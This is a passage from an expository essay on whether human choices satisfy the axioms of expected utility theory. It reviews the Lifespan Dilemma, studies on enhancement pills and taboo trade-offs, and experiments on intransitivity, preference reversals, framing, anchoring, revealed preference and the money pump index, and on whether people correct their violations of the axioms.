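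Someone who accepts many trades and then stops can therefore be consistent. The extra life is worth less to them than it was before, so their refusal need not be arbitrary, even though the trade resembles the one they have just accepted. The drawback of a bounded utility function is that the player will eventually give up an unimaginably longer life to keep less than a millionth of their chance of a long life. In *Lifespan Dilemma*, steven0461 and Yudkowsky say that avoiding the conclusion seems to require either a bounded utility function or giving up expected utility maximisation. Yudkowsky admitted in the original post that the dilemma confused him.

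A player with a preferential gap may have several acceptable stopping points. Suppose they judge lives by both functions above and prefer a trade only if it is better on one and no worse on the other. The first 997 trades are better on both functions, and trading beyond about a million is worse on both. Trades in between are better on one and worse on the other, so the player may stop anywhere in that range.

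Other refusals may be unrelated to the shape of the utility function. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined asking Omega whether they could end the long life if they grew tired of it. Someone with this worry doesn't regard the longer life as better, or doubts that Omega has described it fully. Another commenter recommended just refusing at some step, because human motivations aren't coherent enough to supply a principled place to stop. Doing so protects the player's money, but it means admitting that their preferences were inconsistent.

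Gandhi can foresee that the full series of offers would leave him wanting things he now abhors, so he has a reason to decide in advance where to stop. A lifespan player with an unbounded utility function can foresee the whole series and still want to complete it. They would accept the one-in-10^1000 chance in a single trade if the life on offer were long enough, and stopping early would only make them worse off by their own standard. If the offers never ended, they would also have no best place to stop, as with the endless offers of money.

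### Pills that change who you are

Psychologists have asked people about real or imaginable ways of changing themselves, though usually one change at a time and without payment. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their traits. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered central to who they were. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits in order, from reflexes and rote memory to empathy and kindness. *Putting a Price on Empathy* (Carter, 2015) reports that only 13 per cent of participants would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness.

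The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that people don't want to improve the traits they identify with. Philosophy Etc's *Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)* (2009) objected that participants in the first study could say they wished they were better at something but would not take a pill for it. Only 25 per cent of the reluctance came from people who didn't want to improve, while 40 per cent came from fear of changing who they fundamentally were. That fear was closely tied to how central they thought the trait was. Hanson accepted the correction.

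Many of these refusals therefore seem to come from a value that the offer left out. A person may want to be kinder but also want to remain themselves, or want their kindness to come from their own efforts. Weighing these wants against each other is no more inconsistent than refusing a better-paid job in a city you dislike.

People's responses also depend on the means of improvement. *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, as summarised in *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, asked 293 Americans about an empathy programme for a 13-year-old bully. They were less willing to make the programme mandatory when it used a pill than when it used a video game. They may care about the method itself or suspect that pills are more dangerous.

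Another result from Riis and colleagues is harder to explain by values alone. Advertising slogans that presented a drug as enabling a person's true self, rather than enhancing it, made people more interested and removed their preference for changing less central traits. If both slogans described exactly the same change, at least some participants were responding inconsistently. But the word "enabling" may have led people to expect a smaller change from the drug. Carter points out that the test used ease in meeting new people, which participants considered less central than kindness or empathy, so the slogan might not work as well for those traits.

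A later survey only partly supported the original finding. In *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018) preregistered their predictions and analysed answers from 894 people about an imaginary brain stimulator with no side effects. About half considered using it on themselves and the rest on others. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to use it on eight central traits and eight less central ones, both to enhance a healthy person and to repair a brain injury.

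Overall, whether a trait was central made almost no difference to people's willingness to change it. But people were less willing to change central traits in themselves than in others, even though they rated changing themselves as slightly more morally acceptable. They also preferred repair to enhancement by about 0.4 points. Medaglia and colleagues suggest that people can more easily imagine someone else losing their identity through injury than themselves. The survey involved a different technology from the earlier studies and included injuries, so it doesn't show that the original reluctance was due to chance.

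Answers also depend on what people have just been thinking about. Haslam, Yaden and Medaglia studied 1,328 people in *Moral Framing and Mechanisms Influence Public Willingness to Optimize Cognition* and found that thinking morally reduced willingness to improve cognition, especially by brain stimulation. The moral prompt might have reminded people of something they care about or briefly changed their preferences.

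Carter argues that paying people to become more moral could make them less willing to do it. If the treatment is good for them, they may wonder why anyone is offering so much, and Carter cites evidence that people see higher pay in clinical trials as a sign of higher risk. Gandhi's million dollars could make a real person suspicious in the same way. If a larger payment makes someone less willing to accept, distrust is a likely reason, though they may also find the payment insulting.

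### Things people won't put a price on

The insult may come from what psychologists call a taboo trade-off, an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary, such as money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important and so forbids weighing against ordinary goods.

In their first experiment, 127 students from political groups judged five routine purchases, such as food and legal help, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body organs and adoption rights. On a scale up to 7, average outrage was 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Libertarians expressed little outrage at either, though there were only twelve of them.

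In the second experiment, 228 people judged a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, Johnny, or on other hospital needs. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when the director thought for a long time and chose the other needs. People also disapproved of long thought when he saved Johnny, with outrage at 3.43 if he found the decision difficult and 1.51 if he found it easy. When he had to choose between two dying children, people judged him less harshly for taking his time.

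This evidence suggests that people care about whether someone is willing to consider a price as well as what that person finally chooses. Tetlock and colleagues argue that putting a price on a friendship or a child disqualifies a person from being a true friend or parent. Someone who refuses even to discuss Gandhi's pills may therefore be protecting something they value, and describing the outcome only in terms of money and murders leaves that out.

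People who gave sacred values infinite weight would violate Continuity, but Tetlock and colleagues warn that people may claim to hold such values without acting on them. *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. Accepting the trade is reasonable if people learn that the hospital's "other needs" include saving other children, but if only the wording changes, it is inconsistent to accept one version and refuse the other.

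A sacred value can look like a preferential gap, because adding a little money doesn't settle the choice in either case. But someone with a gap between two options could reasonably take either, while someone protecting a sacred value refuses the money every time. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to repeat the offer and vary the sum. The questions in these surveys were about imaginary treatments or other people's decisions, so the results can't show how many people would take Gandhi's first pill or stop at the fifth.

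## How human choices depart from the axioms

Researchers have also tested the axioms on simpler choices than those about pills and sacred values, often with real money or goods at stake, and have found several kinds of departure. Someone trying to exploit these departures might profit from some kinds but not others, and some may not be inconsistencies.

### Different answers to the same question

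People often change their answer when someone asks them the same question again. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had eight Harvard students choose between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five, which ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Each student saw each of the ten possible pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, mixed with other gambles to make earlier answers hard to remember. Students gave the same answer all 20 times in only two of the 80 combinations of student and pair.

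Variation like this needn't break any axiom, since someone who is indifferent between two gambles can take either. But if a student takes one gamble 15 times out of 20, the student may have a settled preference and sometimes choose by mistake, or the preference may shift. A mistake reveals little about what the student wants. If the preference shifts, the student may be coherent at every moment, yet no single utility function will fit all five sessions.

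This noise also makes the other axioms harder to test. To detect a cycle in someone's preferences, a researcher has to compare at least three answers that the person gave at different moments.

### Cycles or changes of mind?

Tversky designed his gambles to produce cycles. Neighbouring gambles differed by 25 cents in the prize and 1/24 in the probability. The students saw the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, so they could easily ignore a small difference in probability. Tversky expected some of them to choose by prize between neighbouring gambles and by probability between gambles that were far apart.

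One student fitted this description well. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, from $5 down to $4, the student took the one with the larger prize 75 to 85 per cent of the time, but took the $5 gamble over the $4 one only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight students showed cycles in their majority choices, though Tversky had picked these eight from a group of 18 because a preliminary session suggested they were prone to cycles. One of the eight later described the rule quite accurately but, when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

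Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a majority cycle doesn't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. They imagine a student who meets an adviser three times a week and always offers her two places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, and she picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre just as often. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just been teaching, which is a different building each day. Her three daily rankings combine into a cycle, as the rankings of the democrat's three groups of voters did.

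Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. Let P(A, B) be the share of occasions on which someone chooses A over B. If the person has some transitive ranking on every occasion, even a different one each time, then

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

For example, if someone ranks A above B 90 per cent of the time, and B above C 90 per cent of the time, both rankings must hold at once at least 80 per cent of the time, so a transitive person must choose A over C at least that often. The adviser passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A second adviser who chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, fails because the total is 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1. Judged by majority choices alone, the second adviser would pass and the first would fail.

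When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data, six students broke the inequality for at least one group of three gambles, but only one broke it by more than chance could readily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who each made 818 choices, using updated prizes and two further sets of gambles. One student failed the test on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody failed it on the third set, where the prizes were things like film rentals and sandwiches.

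The test can still miss cycles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse of all three the other half. Their preferences are never transitive, but they choose each option half the time in every pair, so the total is only 0.5. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of cyclic preferences might also fit their data. They assume that people draw a new ranking for each choice. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) contrasts this with an approach in which preferences stay fixed for a block of questions and errors cause the variation.

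Later work has found more cycles. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and report that many people violate the majority test in the predicted way, although the adviser example applies to that test too. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choices, because people usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. From two data sets, they concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations of Transitivity were genuine and that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could account for them.

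Cycles seem to be uncommon when the options are few and easy to compare. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 people chose between ways of dividing a budget, and 69 of them made no cycles within any group of related choices. But only 26 kept the same order from one group to the next when the options were transformed to different degrees. So a person's choices can be transitive within one group of questions without revealing a ranking that holds in the next.

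Whether an exploiter can profit from a change in someone's ranking depends on why it changed. The adviser might pay a dollar each day to move the meeting closer, but she would get a shorter walk each time and so lose nothing by her own standards. A person whose ranking drifts for no reason could pay for the same swaps without getting anything of value in return.

### Allais without a violation

Noise causes a similar problem for tests of Independence. In the common-ratio effect, people switch from the safer option to the riskier one when every chance of winning falls by the same proportion. In Yudkowsky's version of Allais's choices, for example, each chance falls to 34 per cent of its original value.

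The cut also shrinks the difference in expected utility between the two options to 34 per cent of what it was. If people make random errors of about the same size both times, errors will decide the second choice more often. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 mildly prefer the safer option and 40 strongly prefer the riskier one. In a standard model of random error, their choices might look like this:

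| | Choose the safer option, first pair | Choose the safer option, second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people who mildly prefer it | 88% | 66% |
| 40 people who strongly prefer the riskier one | under 1% | 12% |
| All 100 people | 53% | 44% |

The majority has switched sides, although everyone's underlying preferences satisfy Independence.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, list several recent studies that attribute Allais-type choices partly to noise or error. In one of these, McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) asked about 900 people online to state values instead of choosing. For example, a participant might say how large the safe prize would have to be to match the risky one, first with the original probabilities and then with the reduced ones. Someone who satisfies Independence should give the same figure both times, and errors should raise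 the second figure about as often as they lower it. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic preference of the kind the common-ratio effect suggests. They also showed how noise could produce the effect in the same people's ordinary choices.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues disagree in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. Using a method that makes weaker assumptions about noise, they find in new experimental data a systematic preference for both the common-ratio effect and Allais's original pattern, which noise can't explain.

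It remains unclear how many people really violate Independence. The share who give Allais's answers is a poor estimate, since some of them would probably answer differently if asked again. But it is too early to attribute the whole effect to noise, partly because asking people to state values introduces its own distortion.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this distortion in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971). They gave 173 students pairs of bets with similar average payouts. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a small chance of a large prize. The students first chose between the bets, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students put a higher price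 on the other one.

Suppose someone would choose a 90 per cent chance of $10 over a 10 per cent chance of $100, but values the first bet at $8 and the second at $12. A trader could sell them the second bet for $12, swap it for the first, and buy the first back for $8. The person would end up with no bet and $4 less. As with the job candidate, someone who foresaw the whole series of trades might refuse the first one.

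Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found that violations of Transitivity or Independence couldn't adequately explain this pattern, even though it looks like a cycle. The main cause was that people put too high a price on bets with a small chance of a large prize. Tversky and colleagues suggest that people give the payoff more weight when pricing a bet than when choosing, because the price and the payoff are both in dollars. The person's choices might all be transitive, and their prices certainly are, since prices are numbers, but the choices conflict with the prices.

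Expected utility theory assumes that people's preferences don't depend on how they are asked about them, so none of the four axioms mentions the method of asking. Someone whose answers depend on the method has no single set of preferences for the axioms to apply to.

Noise can also mimic this pattern. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) assembled 323 experiments that compare how often people choose a safe option with how often they value it more highly. It shows that stable preferences could produce a wide range of gaps between the two rates if we assume very little about noise and how people differ. A gap between group averages is therefore weak evidence of reversals. Noise alone less easily explains why 127 of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students reversed in the same direction every time.

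### Wording and arbitrary numbers

The way an option is described can affect people's choices as much as the way they are asked to choose. In 1981, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72 per cent chose the first. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the first, although the programmes were the same.

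Each student saw only one version, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, about half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. We could make the choices of the mother who wants to be fair to her children consistent by describing the outcomes in more detail, but that works for the students only if it is reasonable to care about the difference between 200 people living and 400 of the 600 dying.

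Irrelevant numbers can also influence what people will pay for an option. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked whether each student would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay for it. The answers could lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

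Yet almost all of the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a computer trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one. Their preferences may fit together well, even though an irrelevant number helped determine how much they would pay. Ariely and colleagues call this "coherent arbitrariness". Chen and colleagues summarise it by saying that arbitrary anchors sway people, but people still respond consistently to significant changes in price, quantity and quality.

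### Plans that don't last

Other people change their minds in a predictable direction as time passes. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had about 100 students at Berkeley divide tedious computer tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. The students assigned roughly 9 per cent less work to the first date when they decided on that date than when they decided in advance. The same students showed very little such inconsistency in decisions about when to receive money.

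A student who becomes ill or busy has a good reason to change the plan. But some students should find they have more free time than they expected, so new information alone shouldn't shift the average much in one direction. Economists often model the shift by assuming that people discount the wait between today and tomorrow more steeply than later waits.

Such a person can satisfy all four axioms on each day, but their preferences on different days conflict, as Gandhi's did after he took his pills. Unlike Gandhi's, the student's preferences change simply as time passes, without anyone having to offer anything.

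### Finding contradictions in purchases

In most of these experiments, people make many similar choices in an hour or so. Economists can test consistency over a longer period by looking at what people buy as prices change.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two goods, which we can call coffee and tea. In the first week, coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2, and a shopper buys one coffee and two teas. In the second week, the prices swap, and the shopper buys two coffees and one tea.

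| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 coffee, 2 teas | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| 2 coffees, 1 tea | $4 | $5 (bought) |

In the first week, the shopper could have bought the second basket and had a dollar left over, so buying the first basket revealed a preference for it. The second week's purchase revealed the opposite preference. If the shopper always prefers more to less, no fixed utility function can explain both purchases.

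The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It forbids a chain of purchases in which each basket cost at least as much as the next would have cost that week, and the last cost more than the first would have cost in the last week. In the 1960s, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy this rule exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with quantity could explain them. The test needs no assumptions about how much someone likes coffee. But it covers only choices between baskets whose contents are certain, so a shopper who passes may still violate Independence.

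Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, gave the test to 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 undergraduates. Participants marked their favourite bundle of crisps and fruit juice on each of eleven lists and received one of the bundles they chose. Among the seven-year-olds, 26 per cent made choices with no contradictions, compared with 62 per cent of the eleven-year-olds and 65 per cent of the undergraduates. Random choices would have avoided contradictions only about 2 per cent of the time.

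Harbaugh and colleagues first tried the test on economics staff and graduate students, who knew the theory and mostly chose extreme bundles to avoid embarrassing themselves. Someone with a perfect score may therefore have followed a safe rule rather than chosen what they liked best.

### The money pump index

GARP tests only whether a shopper's choices are consistent. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how serious a violation is by how much money a trader could make from it. In the coffee and tea example, the trader buys each basket for $4 in the week when it is cheaper and sells it to the shopper for $5 in the other week. The trader makes $2 from the shopper's $10 of spending, so the money pump index is 20 per cent.

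If the shopper buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, and p · x is the cost of x at prices p, then

index = [p · (x − x′) + p′ · (x′ − x)] / (p · x + p′ · x′)

For longer cycles, the trader's gains at each step go on top and the shopper's total spending goes underneath.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the grocery purchases of 494 households at four stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. The purchases included foods such as cereal, coffee, eggs and ice cream, and were grouped into 26 four-week periods to reduce the effect of stocking up during sales. They found violations in 396 households, or 80 per cent, but on average a household's purchases contradicted each other in only about three of the 325 possible pairs of periods. The index averaged about 6 per cent, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average $213 a month on these foods.

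Looking only for cycles of up to four periods made little difference to the average index. There are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles among 26 periods, too many to check one by one. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, found a way to sample cycles of every length and estimated an average index of 6.07 per cent in the same data, against 6.10 per cent from the short cycles. The index for the worst cycle in each household averaged only 9.4 per cent.

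Errors in the price data could account for these small sums. Echenique and colleagues knew the shelf prices but not every coupon discount. When they assumed errors as large as the typical variation in coupons, error could explain every violation. Their test tends to miss real violations, but they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before even 5 per cent of the violations were too big for error to explain.

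They also simulated households that divided the same budgets among the foods at random, and only three or four out of 494 violated GARP. A random shopper who spreads money over hundreds of products probably ends up with much the same mix every month, and so has little chance to make contradictory choices. The share of households with no violations is therefore weak evidence of how rational they are, and the simulation doesn't show that real shoppers are less rational than random ones.

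The index was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households. Echenique and colleagues checked whether changing tastes, such as wanting more ice cream in summer, might explain the violations. The index was no higher between summer and winter than between winter and spring.

### What the trader's profit measures

Echenique and colleagues measure rationality by the profit of an imaginary trader, and Lanier and colleagues give this measure a more practical meaning. They consider a trader who can rearrange all of a shopper's purchases, matching baskets to weeks in whatever way makes the most money. They prove that this trader's profit equals the least the shopper must have overspent, whatever the shopper's utility function. In the coffee and tea example, the shopper lost $2 even without a trader, because buying the same two baskets in the opposite order would have cost $8 instead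 of $10.

This figure is the least possible loss across all utility functions, so the true loss may be larger. It also equals the least possible waste for a shopper who tries to maximise the value of the goods minus their price.

These results assume that a dollar is worth the same to the shopper every week. Suppose someone buys one bag of rice when it costs $1, and two bags after payday, when it costs $2. They spend $5, but could have spent $4 by buying two bags in the first week and one in the second, so the total money pump is $1. The purchases still satisfy GARP, because the shopper spent only $1 in the first week and may not have been able to afford two bags. A shortage of cash can therefore count as irrationality under Lanier and colleagues' measure, though in this case it would not under Echenique and colleagues' index.

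Lanier and colleagues also show that a trader who knows only how often each set of prices and each basket occurs can, in the long run, make as much per week as one who predicts every purchase. Shoppers with stable habits could therefore be easier to exploit than the dean's job candidate, whose preferences the dean had to know in detail. In practice, the trader would have to store the food and persuade people to buy it from a stranger at the full supermarket price.

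### The same people in the laboratory and the shop

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who choose more consistently in experiments also shop more consistently, as they should if consistency is a general skill. The participants were 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Each made 22 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out. The researchers then compared these decisions with the same person's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months.

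| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| People with no GARP violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average cut in budgets needed to remove all violations | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| People whose choices clearly differed from random ones | 77% | 23% |

The average scores were similar, but people's scores in the experiment were almost uncorrelated with their scores in the shop. The result was the same with the money pump index and two other measures.

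The difference between gambling and buying food explains only part of this. In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided tokens between two risky accounts, tokens between themselves and a stranger, and a budget between ham and tomatoes. Their scores on the three tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41. Within the supermarket, the correlations between different foods and between different years were mostly positive but below 0.2.

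Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one. In the experiment, scores depended on practice, simple rules and cognitive ability, whereas in the shop they depended on factors such as the season, the time of day and discounts. Another possible explanation, given the last row of the table, is that supermarket scores are mostly noise. Such scores would hardly correlate with anything, even if some people really are more consistent than others. Noise would also explain why scores from the same shop in different years agree so poorly.

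### How much inconsistency costs

The 6 per cent in Echenique and colleagues' data overstates what the average household stood to lose, because it applies only to the periods in which purchases contradict each other. Food for two periods cost about $426, and 6 per cent of that is about $26. If a household had three contradictory pairs of periods, with no period in more than one pair, a trader exploiting them could have made about $77 over two years. That is 1.4 per cent of the roughly $5,500 the household would have spent on these foods in that time, and some of it may come from errors in the prices.

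People can lose much more when they have to value something unfamiliar. The students with the highest social security numbers offered an average of $40 more for a keyboard than those with the lowest, who offered less than $20. When people shop regularly, they buy familiar goods at posted prices, so they rarely have to work out from scratch what a box of cereal is worth.

GARP would not detect the students' problem, however, because it compares a person's purchases only with one another. Someone who values wine too highly because of an irrelevant number, but buys less of it whenever the price rises, can have a money pump index of zero. The small losses in the supermarket are therefore good evidence that households' purchases are mostly consistent, but not that they would have wanted the same things if they had started from a different number.

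## Whether people regard their inconsistencies as mistakes

A money pump index measures how much a trader could make from someone's choices, but not what that person would think of the choices if they noticed the conflict. They might change an answer, as they would correct a mistake in adding up a bill. In that case they already accept the axiom as a standard, and an adviser who helps them follow it is helping them by their own judgment. Or they might understand the conflict and keep both answers. The axiom may then be the wrong standard for them, and an adviser who enforced it would override what they want.

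Gustafsson's case for the axioms doesn't depend on whether people regard their inconsistencies as mistakes, because a set of preferences could be irrational even if everyone who had it approved of it. But defenders of the axioms have also relied on the idea that sensible people accept them on reflection, and experiments can test this.

Leonard Savage is the most famous example. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais presented him with a pair of choices, and Savage's answers conflicted with his own theory. After thinking it over, he revised his answers to fit the theory, and he later wrote that he had "corrected an error".

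The argument for changing is easiest to follow if a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles Allais's gambles.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

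Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take, so they give you no reason to favour either. Tickets 1 to 11 pay the same amounts in the second choice as in the first. Anyone who takes the safer option in one choice should therefore take it in the other. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and his theory uses it in place of Independence. Allais thought that tickets 12 to 100 matter because in the first choice they help make $1 million certain, and a person can reasonably value certainty.

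John Broome objects to arguments that assume people can reason their way into meeting the requirements of rationality. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) argue that Savage's reasoning survives this objection. But Savage had invented the theory he was defending, so his change of mind is little evidence of how other people would respond.

### Hearing the argument

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people choices like Allais's, showed them an argument against the answers they had given, and let them choose again. Violating the independence axiom remained the most common response. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this test had only 29 participants and used imaginary money.

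In a study published in 2024, the economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. Participants who had violated the sure-thing principle read Savage's argument, and those who had respected it read Allais's. The number of people violating the principle barely changed, from 60 before reading to 61 afterwards, because 32 of the 60 violators switched to respecting it and 33 of the other 87 switched to violating it.

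The arguments did affect which violations people committed. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern (safer, then riskier) and its reverse. After the arguments, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument in favour of the reverse pattern, and 16 of the people who showed it switched to consistent answers. People seem more willing to correct a violation when they can't think of a reason for it.

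Humphrey and Kruse consider Allais's argument the more persuasive, because 31 people switched from consistent answers to Allais's pattern and only 16 switched the other way. But 87 people started with consistent answers and at most 42 started with Allais's pattern, so the two arguments may have been about equally persuasive. Even so, fewer than half of the people who started with Allais's pattern switched to consistent answers after reading the argument for doing so. Herweg and colleagues report that another study by Humphrey and Kruse, in 2025, also found that people often kept their inconsistent answers.

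Participants might have switched just to please the experimenter. If so, about the same share should have switched after reading either argument, but 53 per cent switched after reading Savage's and 36 per cent after reading Allais's. Kruse also found in separate work that people were just as likely to switch after reading one argument as after reading both. It is harder to tell why people refused to switch. Someone who kept Allais's answers may have understood Savage's argument and rejected it, or may never have followed it.

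### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the axioms before giving them any gambles to choose between. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered six rules. Two were Transitivity and Independence. The others were:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if you choose a gamble from a set of three, you also choose it when one of the other two is missing.
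- **Stochastic dominance:** you choose a gamble if, for every amount of money, it gives you a better chance of winning more than that amount.
- **Branch independence:** if two gambles share a part, replacing that part in both of them doesn't change which you choose. This is the ticket argument stated as a rule.
- **Consistency:** you make the same choice whenever you face the same pair.

In the first stage, participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or choose for themselves. For example, if someone accepted Transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would give them A instead of C. Any of their decisions could determine what they earned.

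Nielsen and Rehbeck included six control rules, each reversing one of the axioms, to test whether people accepted the axioms only because they liked handing over decisions or thought the experimenter wanted them to agree. The control for Transitivity gave C to someone who had chosen A over B and B over C. Participants accepted the real axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the controls about 10 per cent of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything.

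In the second stage, the participants answered 33 questions about gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken these questions from earlier experiments because people tended to violate the axioms when answering them. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had declined it, a difference that chance could explain.

In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. The table omits a few cases in which their changes didn't fit any of its columns.

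| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
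| All six controls | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When participants resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they kept the axiom and changed their choices nearly four times out of five, whereas they usually resolved conflicts with a control by dropping the control. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the standards of the people who make them, though they warn against generalising from their particular questions.

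More than a third of the conflicts with the axioms remained, some perhaps because people were tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, and people had more conflicts to review, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unchanged at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. But a person can also accept a rule in general and want an exception in a particular case, as when someone who believes in keeping promises breaks one in an emergency.

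### Which axioms people correct themselves to follow

The overall figure of 47 per cent depends heavily on which questions Nielsen and Rehbeck asked most often, because stochastic dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts. They also treated each decision as separate evidence, although many decisions came from the same person.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data to correct for this, comparing each axiom with its own control. People preferred all six axioms to their controls. But they were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its control only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. There was no reliable difference for independence, stochastic dominance, branch independence or consistency.

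This result doesn't show that people stood by their violations of the other four. Participants corrected 79 per cent of their conflicts with consistency, but so few had accepted its control that only seven conflicts were available for comparison.

The evidence about Independence is stronger, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with Independence and in the same share of conflicts with its reverse. Some may simply have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen.

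People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit Independence 36 per cent of the time and dropped it 17 per cent of the time. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. If a better grasp of Independence led people to accept it, we would expect the opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat this result as only suggestive.

Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, participants corrected only 21 per cent of their violations of the axiom, compared with 7 per cent of their violations of its control. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but by the same measure, participants in the original laboratory experiment corrected 71 and 17 per cent.

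The new participants also accepted the axiom 78 per cent of the time and its control 51 per cent. These figures add up to 129 per cent, so at least 29 per cent of participants must have accepted both rules, which contradict each other. Some of them probably misunderstood the rules or paid little attention, and others may have been happy to let any rule determine their choices.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple axioms but fail to recognise violations of complex ones. Independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance all involve combining gambles, which many people find difficult. Stochastic dominance is the best example because few people would object in principle to a better chance of more money. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, 90 per cent of participants accepted the rule, yet they left half of the conflicts between their choices and the rule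 unresolved. If people can miss a violation of dominance even after an explanation, they can also miss a violation of Independence.

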